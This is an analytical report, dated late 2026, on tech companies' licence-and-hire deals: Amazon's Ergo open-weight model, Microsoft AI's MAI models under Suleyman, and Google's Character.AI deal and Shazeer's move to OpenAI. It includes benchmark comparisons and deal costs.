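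Amazon had tuned Ergo for its own chips, so TechCrunch wondered how easily others could run it, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Nine cloud providers, including Amazon, were already offering the model by December 3, and the cheapest charged 10 percent less than Amazon, according to *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

### How Ergo compares

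In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models and five closed ones on 12 tests. Of these, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the most capable closed models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six of the tests appear below, and higher scores are better.

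| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own coding test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
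| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 68.5 |

Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA. In Amazon's headline charts for both tests, Ergo ranked second to Kimi, but Amazon left Fable 5.2 out of those charts and listed it only in the full table. With Fable included, Ergo drops to third on both tests, which is still a strong result for such a cheap model.

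On harder and longer tasks, the closed models were far ahead of Ergo. Ergo solved about a fifth of the tasks in Ultra Long Horizon, while Fable 5.2 solved nearly three quarters. On AI SWE, which uses real tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo was 20 points behind Opus 5.5 and 15 behind GPT-6 Astra, but it beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 (55.3) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8). Amazon kept the AI SWE tasks out of the training data and considers them the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform for customers.

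Among open-weight models, Ergo came first on all three of Amazon's own tests, but Kimi beat it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon might say that some developers tune their models for the public tests, which raises their scores. Another explanation is that a group inside Amazon naturally builds a model that is good at Amazon's kind of work. Both could be true. A customer whose work is nothing like Amazon's has reason to give the public tests more weight. On GDPval-AA, a public test of office work, Ergo trailed five of the seven other open models, though by less than three points.

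Amazon has a stronger case that Ergo is efficient. On AI SWE, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. Dividing cost by the share of tasks solved gives about $2.16 per solved task for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi, a wider gap because Ergo also solved more of the tasks. Amazon did not publish the same figures for the closed models, so customers can't tell from this comparison whether Opus 5.5 would be worth paying more for.

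The AutomationBench-AA scores come from a public leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so Ergo's narrow lead over Opus 5.5 there does not depend on Amazon's own runs. Ergo scored 1,615 on the firm's test of longer office projects, above GPT-6 Astra (1,570) but below Kimi (1,672) and Opus 5.5 (1,797).

Ergo did less well on Agent Arena, an index that draws on millions of user sessions instead of a fixed set of questions. It ranked first among US open-weight models, fourth among all open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). Its score of 1,108 was only four points higher than that of the next US model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines Lab. Its median cost per task was low, at 28 cents. These figures date from three days after the release and may well change.

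### Had Amazon left the frontier race?

Ergo shows that Amazon was still building large models of its own, which settles part of the dispute that The Next Web's July article had started. Wood told Fried that more models would follow.

It is less clear whether Amazon is competing at the frontier. In June, DeSantis wanted one of the most capable models on the market, and Ergo isn't one. Judging by its scores, Amazon appears to be close behind on ordinary tasks and far behind on the hardest ones. Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", which is defensible if the frontier means the best open models. Fried judges that the new American open-weight models, including Ergo, trail the frontier but help some businesses cut their costs.

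Analysts mostly read the release as a change of strategy. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". He saw a familiar pattern of Amazon making its own version of a service it already sells for others. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency and had to "take a step backwards to take more steps forwards". LeMagIT compared Amazon with Microsoft, which also wants models of its own that are good enough for its own needs and those of its customers.

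There was demand for such a model. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) in July that companies were moving from big, expensive models to cheaper open ones. Uber, for example, had used up its annual AI budget in four months. Many of the leading open models came from China, and Wood saw a gap for a capable one from a trusted American company. Amazon can afford to give the weights away because it earns money whenever a customer runs the model on its cloud.

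Amazon will keep selling Anthropic's models alongside its own, which may be why DeSantis could release a cheap, fast model first and leave the hardest tasks for later.

### A leader's success or a team's?

Ergo is the best evidence so far that one of Amazon's two deals succeeded, but the model is linked to the deal mainly through Abbeel. Amazon signed the launch announcement as Frontier Model Research and credited no individuals. DeSantis gave the presentation and Wood spoke to the press. The most recent clear confirmation that Abbeel led the group, reported by GeekWire, dates from July. It can be inferred that he probably still led it in December, since a change of leader so close to a major release would have attracted attention.

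It is unknown how many other Covariant people worked on Ergo. Amazon hired them for its robotics division, and nothing public shows whether Chen, Duan or the engineers followed Abbeel into language models. It is also unclear how many of them are still at Amazon. The Adept deal may deserve some of the credit, since Adept's team specialized in agents and Ergo is a model for agents.

Abbeel has already stayed at Amazon longer than Luan, who left after 20 months. Abbeel had been there for almost 23 months when the company confirmed his role in July. He also got a leading part in Amazon's main model, which Luan, as Adept's founder, had seemed likely to get under the Adept deal.

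Amazon could hardly have planned this in August 2024, when it was buying help for its warehouses. The license it paid for covered robotic models and probably contributed little to Ergo. The deal proved valuable because it meant a respected researcher was already on the payroll when the head of AI left and the company needed someone to run a new group. On that view, the deal was partly a bet on a person's future usefulness, and a cheap one at Amazon's scale. The company expected to spend $220 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, or $380 million about every 15 hours.

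## Microsoft and Inflection: a hired team given a whole division

Microsoft built a new division around Inflection's leaders and moved some of its own best-known products into it, whereas Amazon placed the teams it hired in existing divisions. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's former chief executive, still led the Microsoft division in October 2026. By then he no longer ran those products, but he had the computing power to train frontier models, which Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had restricted when he arrived.

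### What Microsoft paid for

Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. He started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Its main product was Pi, a chatbot trained to give emotional support. In 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion, some of it from Microsoft, to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it struggled to find a large market, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*.

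Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spent several months trying to recruit Suleyman, who wanted to bring his staff with him. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had offered to hire him and many of his colleagues into a new organization, but Altman went back to OpenAI. Four months later, Microsoft carried out much the same plan with Inflection.

Microsoft paid about $650 million for the license and the waiver, and most of Inflection's 70 employees joined Microsoft. Competition authorities in Britain and Germany examined the deal, and neither blocked it. Inflection's investors were to receive the promised $1.10 or $1.50 per dollar invested and also kept their shares in the company. At $1.10 per dollar, the 2023 round alone comes to $1.43 billion, about $780 million more than Microsoft paid. If Inflection paid everyone in cash, the rest must have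 come from money it had raised to build models.

The cost per person-year can't be worked out exactly, but it was at least $3.4 million. That figure assumes that all 70 employees moved and none had left by early December 2026, for a total of about 190 person-years. The real cost is higher, since some people never moved and others have presumably left. This is in the same range as the Adept deal, which cost $4 million or more per person-year. Microsoft also got the license, although Inflection's models of early 2024 would have few buyers now.

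### A division on the first day

Nadella set out the new structure in a memo to staff, which Microsoft published as *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*. Suleyman became chief executive of a new organization called Microsoft AI, joined the company's senior leadership team and reported directly to Nadella. Simonyan became chief scientist of Microsoft AI. The teams for the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser began reporting to Suleyman, as did a generative AI group.

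The head of a 70-person startup took over products with a great many users and the people who had built them. At Amazon, David Luan of Adept reported to the head of the AI division and ran one group inside it.

Suleyman's mandate had limits that matter for judging his results. Rajesh Jha kept Copilot for Microsoft 365, the version that businesses buy with Word and Excel, though Nadella wanted him to work closely with Suleyman. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, stayed in charge of overall AI strategy and partnerships, including the one with OpenAI, which Nadella called "our most strategic and important partnership". Suleyman's team had built large language models at Inflection, but Microsoft asked it to improve consumer products that ran on OpenAI's models.

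Microsoft also lost a senior executive by putting newcomers in charge of existing teams. Under the memo, Mikhail Parakhin, who had led Copilot, Bing and Edge, would report to Suleyman. He declined the job in less than a week, according to Thurrott's *Mikhail Parakhin Steps Aside in the Wake of Microsoft AI Reorg*, which also called it odd that only outsiders led the new organization. A buyer that keeps a hired team in a separate lab, as Amazon did, avoids this problem, but the lab is then easier to close.

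### Copilot under Suleyman

In October 2024 Microsoft released a redesigned consumer Copilot that closely resembled Pi, with a voice mode, a softer look and a warmer, more encouraging manner. It is one of the clearest examples in these deals of a hired team's taste showing up in the buyer's product.

The hire didn't make Copilot popular. In March 2026, GeekWire cited estimates from the traffic tracker Statcounter that put Copilot at a low single-digit share of the world's chatbot use, far behind ChatGPT. Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paying users, about 3 percent of Microsoft 365 users.

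The second number is quoted more often, but it is a less fair measure of Suleyman's work than the chatbot share, because Jha's organization was building that version. The chatbot share is poor, though Suleyman had some excuse. ChatGPT had a long lead, and an assistant built on OpenAI's models could hardly be much more capable than OpenAI's own, so Copilot had to attract users with its personality and its place in Windows and Bing. Microsoft had hired excellent researchers, but it gave them the job of attracting users, which their startup had done least well. Inflection had already tried to win people over with a pleasant personality, and Pi had struggled too.

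In March 2026 Nadella took Copilot away from Suleyman. He combined the consumer and business versions under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had joined Microsoft the year before and ran product and growth in Suleyman's division. Suleyman kept the work on AI models.

### What the OpenAI contract allowed

That work had started late because of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI in return for access to its models. Under the older agreement, Microsoft could not pursue AGI on its own or train a model with more than a set amount of computation, according to *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026).

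Within those limits, Microsoft tried cheaper methods. One was distillation, in which a developer uses a strong model to generate large amounts of text and trains a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model can do nearly as well on certain tasks, and Microsoft could sell it as it pleased. The Information reported in 2024 that Microsoft had seemed to be increasing its commitment to this approach, but that a change of leadership in Suleyman's unit suggested the effort was over. Distillation also leaves a company that wants independence reliant on a better model to copy.

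Lockwood notes in a technical summary that Microsoft AI also trained a model, MAI-1, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. So the contract did not stop all large-scale work, though it kept the team from trying to match OpenAI.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new contract in October 2025. It let Microsoft pursue AGI independently and use OpenAI's models to speed up its research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft provides update on its AI efforts following OpenAI partnership change* (2025). Less than two weeks later, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead. Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks. Simonyan and other core researchers moved to the new effort, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

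Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that he had been working toward "self-sufficiency" for about a year while also trying to extend the OpenAI partnership through 2030. He called the result a "best-of-both environment". If Microsoft's own models fell short, it could keep using OpenAI's, much as Amazon could fall back on Anthropic's.

Because of the contract, Microsoft could not fully use the skill for which Inflection's researchers were best known for 19 months after hiring them. Its lack of a frontier model in 2024 and most of 2025 is therefore weak evidence against Suleyman's team. It is stronger evidence that Microsoft hired them before it had suitable work for them, unless it was already planning to renegotiate.

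### The models of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, at its Build developer conference, Microsoft announced seven models of its own: two for images, two for speech, and one each for transcription, coding and reasoning. The reasoning model, MAI Thinking 1, is the best test of whether the division could build a large language model from scratch.

Like Amazon's Ergo, MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture of experts. It has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes two main stages of training. First, the team used about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to train a base model, MAI-Base-1, to predict the next token in 30 trillion tokens of text. They excluded the text they could detect as written by other language models. Then they used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics,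 one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combined them into a single model.

The team did not distill other companies' models. This makes the scores more impressive, because the model had to learn to reason without examples of another model's reasoning to copy. It also means Microsoft could repeat the process without OpenAI's help.

Most of the published comparisons come from Microsoft. The table shows who produced each one, including those for later models.

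| Model and test | Result | Who made the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Thinking 1 on SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software) | 52.8%, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 | Microsoft, using Anthropic's published score for Opus |
| MAI Thinking 1 on AIME (competition mathematics) | 97.0% on the 2025 questions, 94.5% on those of 2026 | Microsoft |
| MAI Thinking 1 on LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 87.7% | Microsoft |
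| MAI Thinking 1 against Claude Sonnet 4.6, blind ratings | Won 49%, tied 6%, lost 45% | Raters from Surge, a partner of Microsoft |
| MAI Thinking 1 against Claude Opus 4.6, blind ratings | Won 43%, tied 5%, lost 52% | Raters from Surge, a partner of Microsoft |
| MAI-Image-2.5, image editing | Second place | Arena, a public leaderboard |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5, errors in 43 languages | Lowest average, and first in 18 of the languages | Microsoft, on a public dataset |
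| MAI-Base-2 against the base model of GPT-5.6 | Better, with a quarter of the training computation | Microsoft, in private |
| MAI Code 2 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% of the performance at 5% of the price | Microsoft |

The blind ratings covered 1,276 tasks, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) presents them as a win over Sonnet. The raters preferred Microsoft's model only narrowly, by an average of 0.07 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, with a margin of error of 0.06. They preferred Opus to Microsoft's model by the same amount, a result that appears in the technical report but not in the announcement or in Suleyman's speech at Build.

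The raters liked Microsoft's model for its concision, relevance, style and tone. It was roughly equal to Sonnet on factual accuracy, completeness and following instructions. Pi also specialized in conversational manner, so the model's style and tone may reflect Inflection's influence, though any company that trains on people's preferences can get a similar effect.

At Build, Suleyman described the training data as "clean and commercially licenced", but the programmer Simon Willison read the technical report and found that most of the web text came from Microsoft's own crawl of about 1.2 trillion public web pages. Willison (2026) thinks the data has the same licensing problems as that of every other major language model. Suleyman also said that a version tuned for Excel was comparable to GPT-5.4 and up to ten times more efficient, but according to a footnote in the published speech, Microsoft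 AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the efficiency figure is projected from list prices and estimated serving costs.

The industry site TestingCatalog judged in *Microsoft Build 2026 recap, from Windows to Copilot, all AI* (2026) that neither the reasoning model nor the coding model was a frontier model. That is fair, and Microsoft itself described MAI Thinking 1 as a medium-sized model that was strong for its class. The model was also slow to reach customers. In June developers had to request access, and Microsoft didn't open a public preview to everyone until August.

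The models spread sooner inside Microsoft's own products. The small coding model began rolling out in June to about 10 percent of individual users of VS Code, Microsoft's programming editor. In July the company was running one of its models in Excel and found it on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks, at lower cost, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026). This is also Microsoft's own finding, but it is being tested in practice, because customers will complain if Excel gets noticeably worse.

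### MAI-Base-2

On October 15, 2026, Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a much larger base model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion for each token. Microsoft trained it on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. According to the June report, 51 hours of delays made up a tenth of the main run for MAI-Base-1, which implies that the run took about three weeks. It used half as many chips, so the new run took roughly three and a half times as much chip time.

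Microsoft's main claim for MAI-Base-2 was efficiency. By its own measurements, the model used computation 6.3 to 12.7 times more efficiently than MAI-Base-1, and needed 4.2 to 12.3 times less computation than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a comparable Chinese base model, to reach similar results.

The June report explains how Microsoft calculates such ratios, and it presumably used much the same method in October. Researchers train a series of models of the older design at increasing sizes. They measure each one's loss, which shows how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and fit a curve:

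L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and A, α and E are constants. E is the loss that would remain however long training went on. The researchers then use the curve to find how much computation the old design would have needed to match the new design's loss. The efficiency gain is that amount divided by the computation the new design actually used.

Because the curve flattens out, a modest improvement in prediction counts as a large saving. If α were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, a twelvefold gain would mean the avoidable part of the loss had fallen by about 22 percent. That is a real advance, but it would not make the model twelve times as good.

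Suleyman made a bolder claim to employees the same day, saying that the new base model outperformed the one behind GPT-5.6 and that Microsoft had used a quarter of the computation OpenAI had. Business Insider obtained his remarks, and 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品* (2026) describes them in detail. Microsoft had privately compared the models on tests of how well they predict patterns in information, using technical information it had about OpenAI's model. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

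Microsoft probably knows more about OpenAI's models than any other outsider, so the comparison may well be accurate. But Suleyman had good reason to present it favorably to his own staff, and a base model is only the first stage of a product. Unlike GPT-5.6, MAI-Base-2 had not been through the extensive further training that makes a model useful. By October OpenAI had also moved on to GPT-6. Ehsan (2026) noted in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that the market barely reacted, which suggests investors weren't much impressed.

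In November Microsoft released seven more models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) compares them with the newest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly on price. MAI Code 2, for example, reached 98 percent of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price. These are Microsoft's figures, and they could understate the gap in quality if the missing 2 percent consists of the hardest problems. Microsoft still listed MAI Thinking 1 as its reasoning model, so customers could not yet judge how well MAI-Base-2 performed in general use.

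Microsoft had become less dependent on OpenAI, but in October it was still using OpenAI's models in Copilot and selling them through its cloud. Its stake in OpenAI may have been worth more than $100 billion.

### How much of this is Inflection's work?

Two and a half years after the deal, the Inflection team's contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's. Suleyman, the clearest link to the team, has been at Microsoft far longer than Luan was at Amazon. His Microsoft shares vest over ten years, which gives him a strong reason to stay through a change of role.

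Simonyan matters more for the technical work. He had been Inflection's chief scientist, took the same title at Microsoft AI, and was still there when Suleyman formed the superintelligence team in November 2025. It is unclear whether he held the same position a year later, or how many of the other Inflection hires remain. The technical report on MAI Thinking 1 lists its author only as "The Microsoft AI Team".

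Meanwhile Suleyman had recruited widely. *11 executives and researchers who left Google in 2025* lists several people who joined his division, including Adam Sadovsky, who had spent nearly 18 years at Google, and Sonal Gupta, a principal engineer at DeepMind. They joined through ordinary hiring, without a license fee.

The most important recruit was Ali Farhadi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who had run the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. He joined in March 2026 as a corporate vice president under Suleyman, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. GeekWire reported that he was head of the superintelligence team by August. Farhadi had previously stayed at Apple for more than three years after it bought his startup, Xnor.ai.

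Microsoft announced MAI Thinking 1 less than three months after Farhadi joined, so most of the people who planned it and trained its base model must have been there before him. Simonyan had been their chief scientist until at least the previous November. The team trained MAI-Base-2 in August and September, when Farhadi was in charge. MAI Thinking 1 is therefore better evidence for the value of the Inflection deal than MAI-Base-2, though the newer model is stronger.

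The license may also have helped. Sean White, who replaced Suleyman at Inflection, told Tech Brew in *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that few companies know how to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that Microsoft could do it because it had licensed Inflection's code. He was exaggerating, since Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a model with 530 billion parameters by 2022. But the license probably saved the new team time in its first year by letting its members keep using methods they already knew. By 2026 Microsoft was describing a training system it had built in-house.

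The deal gave Microsoft AI its leadership and its first group of researchers, and those leaders then attracted others. This was very valuable to a company that was starting late. But Farhadi's appointment shows that Microsoft could hire a prominent research leader without such a deal once it had a serious project and enough chips to offer.

### Was Suleyman demoted?

GeekWire described the March 2026 reorganization as a narrowing of Suleyman's role, in a report that also covered Copilot's weak position in the market. Nadella and Suleyman instead presented it as a way for him to concentrate on something more important, in memos that Microsoft published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*.

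The facts of the reorganization favor the first reading. Suleyman lost Microsoft's main consumer AI product. Andreou, who had worked for him, rose to the same rank of executive vice president and began reporting to Nadella, and only secondarily to Suleyman. Suleyman's account of why he came to Microsoft looks like hindsight. He wrote in his memo that he had arrived with "an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence", but Nadella's 2024 memo doesn't mention superintelligence and gives the new organization's purpose as advancing Copilot and other consumer products and research. A contract also kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI at the time, so it could hardly have hired him for anything more ambitious.

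But the timing and the resources support the second. Suleyman had set up the superintelligence team four months earlier, as soon as the new contract allowed it. He and Nadella both wrote that they had been working toward the change for some time, and he still reported to Nadella. Most importantly, Microsoft later let his division use 16,000 of Nvidia's most sought-after chips for more than a month. It needed such chips for paying customers, and companies don't usually give up resources like that for an executive they are easing out.

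Both readings are partly right. Suleyman had not made Copilot a success, and he lost the job of running it. His new work suited him and his researchers better, and Microsoft badly wanted it done because its own models would cost less to run than OpenAI's. If Copilot had been thriving, Nadella might still have split the two jobs, but he would have had less reason to give the product to someone else.

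Farhadi's promotion complicates the "focus" reading a little. In November 2025 Suleyman wrote that he would lead the superintelligence team himself, but nine months later someone else was its head. Farhadi's priorities also seem different from Suleyman's. He told GeekWire that the next contests in AI would be over cost, reliability and specialized models, and when asked about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means." The models Microsoft released in November emphasized price, which fits Farhadi's priorities better than it fits the goal of superintelligence.

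### Inflection under Sean White

White took over a company with cash, a well-regarded chatbot and very few of the people who had built it. He hired new leaders and shifted the company's focus to business customers. In October 2024 Inflection AI opened its models to outside developers and launched Inflection for Enterprise, a version that businesses could adapt to their own data and policies. The company said in the announcement that it had been "refounded" under White.

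Inflection's pitch rested on privacy and on Pi's conversational skill, which came from a dataset the company had spent two years building. Customers could run the model on their own machines, so that sensitive data never left their networks. White told Tech Brew in March 2025 about a wealth management firm that needed both, although he couldn't name it. Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models* reported that Ted Shelton, the chief operating officer, argued that companies should own their AI.

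White bought two small companies, BoostKPI for data analysis and Jelled.ai for work with email and other office systems. He also partnered with UiPath, which makes software for automating office tasks. White found Adept's original idea of an agent that reads the screen exciting, but said the approach worked only 40 percent of the time. So he preferred to have a language model interpret a request and UiPath's more predictable software carry it out.

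Inflection gave up competing at the frontier. White said that some companies were trying to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips and that "we're not going to go into that race". He called the pursuit of AGI a distraction. Inflection was still training new models, some of them larger than its old ones. White described the decision as a matter of purpose, and he may have meant it, but the company could not have kept competing anyway after paying its investors so much and losing most of its researchers.

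White stressed that Microsoft had received a copy of Inflection's code but none of its users' information. He kept Pi running for free, partly because Inflection is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. Pi's users therefore fared better than they might have in an ordinary acqui-hire.

Inflection's business seems to have stayed small. In March 2025, a year after the deal, White counted hundreds of paying users of the service for developers. By January 2026, Inflection was offering an "AI Studio" and promoting "sovereign AI", its term for models that customers own instead of rent, according to the blog post *Inflection AI’s "Studio" Pivot* (2026). This was much the same offer as in 2024 under a new name. Suleyman's division at Microsoft now sells something similar, tuning models for individual companies and promising that they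 alone will control the result. It is unclear how many customers Inflection has today, or whether it makes a profit.

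## Google and Character.AI: $2.7 billion for a founder who left within two years

Google paid about four times as much for its deal with Character.AI as Microsoft paid for its deal with Inflection, mainly to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. He helped lead work on Google's Gemini models for almost two years and then went to OpenAI. By the end of October 2026, a new Gemini model had taken first place in a leading ranking, and Character.AI was in bankruptcy court.

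### Why the founders left Google in 2021

Shazeer joined Google in 2000. He and seven others wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. He and his colleague Daniel De Freitas wanted Google to offer the public a chatbot, and the company had built one called Meena. Google never approved its release, according to Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026). Contrary Research reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked both men to stay, but they left in late 2021.

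That November they founded the company that became Character.AI. Its early chatbots included travel planners and language tutors. But millions of people came to exchange messages with imitations of anime characters, television personalities and historical figures, as Huang described in The Information. Users created most of the characters. In March 2023 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, although it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

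Character.AI's popularity was expensive because the company trained its own models and ran them for a huge number of long conversations. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, then or later. These figures come from a court declaration by the company's last chief executive, which the news site 404 Media obtained and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes. Larger companies were also releasing chatbots. Like Adept, Character.AI needed much more money or a buyer.

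### The terms of August 2024

Character.AI announced the deal on August 2, 2024. Google received a non-exclusive license to the startup's language model technology, and the two founders returned to Google (Cai, 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*). About 30 members of the research team, out of a staff of roughly 130, moved to Google DeepMind, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. That is a much smaller share than at Adept or Inflection.

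Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. The deal required Shazeer to return to Google, Quartz reports. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who thought the company had been too timid about releasing AI products, was key to bringing him back, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

Character.AI's investors did far better than Adept's or Inflection's. They received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the 2023 round. The $150 million invested in that round would have become about $375 million in less than 18 months. Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake, according to sources cited by Futurism.

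Character.AI used Google's money to buy out its investors and then distributed ownership among the employees who stayed, according to Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a forum summary of a Financial Times report. On paper, this was generous compared with deals that leave the remaining staff with worthless options. But the employees now owned a business that lost money every month, and it had no investors left who might put in more to protect their stake.

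It is unclear how much cash Character.AI kept. The buyout price valued it at $2.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2025). If Google paid $2.7 billion and every share had been bought at the buyout price, about $200 million would have been left over, enough for a little over 14 months of computing at the 2024 rate. This is only a rough guess, because the $2.5 billion and $2.7 billion figures are rounded and come from different reports.

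### Shazeer's work on Gemini

Google made Shazeer a vice president of engineering and one of three technical leaders of Gemini, with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. He was specifically tasked with improving its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. He also led pre-training for a new generation of Gemini, according to a report by The Information cited in 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text.

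Gemini improved a great deal in this period. When Shazeer returned, Google was widely seen as trailing OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Arena, a public leaderboard, in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same that November.

His share of the credit is hard to establish. Gemini 2.5 appeared less than eight months after he came back, so other people must have made many of the decisions behind it. Google's technical report on that model family lists more than 3,000 authors. Gemini 3 is better evidence of his contribution because it came 15 months after his return, which is long enough for a technical leader to influence a model from the start. But Dean and Vinyals were also leading the project, and Google had its own chips and a very large budget.

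Shazeer also hadn't finished the job Google brought him back to do. The Decoder wrote in June 2026 that Google's reasoning models still hadn't caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due that month but was late. If Shazeer deserves some credit for Gemini 3, he presumably also bears some responsibility for the delay.

### The move to OpenAI

On June 17, 2026, Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had been back at Google for about 22 months, a little longer than David Luan spent at Amazon. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that Shazeer would head its research on model architecture. He was to work on new designs and on improving the Transformer. Sam Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it "only took 10 years".

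Shazeer called the decision to leave difficult and didn't explain it. Huxiu blames Google's bureaucracy, claiming that new chat products still needed months of review by several departments. Shazeer had much the same complaint in 2021, but blaming bureaucracy for this departure is Huxiu's interpretation. Some of his online posts, on transgender people and on colleagues' views about Gaza, had also reportedly caused friction at DeepMind.

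Neither company disclosed his pay. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that OpenAI had an advantage in recruiting because it was preparing to go public. Shares in a company about to go public may have more room to rise than Alphabet's.

The hundreds of millions that Shazeer reportedly made from the 2024 deal were for shares he already owned. Unless the contract held some of that money back, he could keep it however long he stayed. It isn't known whether any of it depended on his staying, or how much Google stock he gave up by leaving. The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* treats the deal as a test of large retention packages and concludes that "money buys presence but not permanence". Suleyman's Microsoft shares, which vest over ten years, are a much stronger reason to stay. The Character.AI deal shows that making a founder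 rich at the start doesn't keep him, but it is weaker evidence of whether vesting would have.

It is unclear whether De Freitas is still at Google or how many of the 30 researchers remain. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) mentions that both founders had returned to Google but not that Shazeer later left, so it is poor evidence of where De Freitas works now.

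### Google without its Gemini leaders

Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. On August 5, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini.

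Dean announced the same day that he was leaving after 27 years to start a company, Discovery Loop, that would automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Vinyals and two other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, went with him. All three of Gemini's technical leaders had announced they were leaving within seven weeks of each other. Google kept a connection to Dean's group by investing in the company and supplying it with computing power, whereas Shazeer had gone to a direct competitor.

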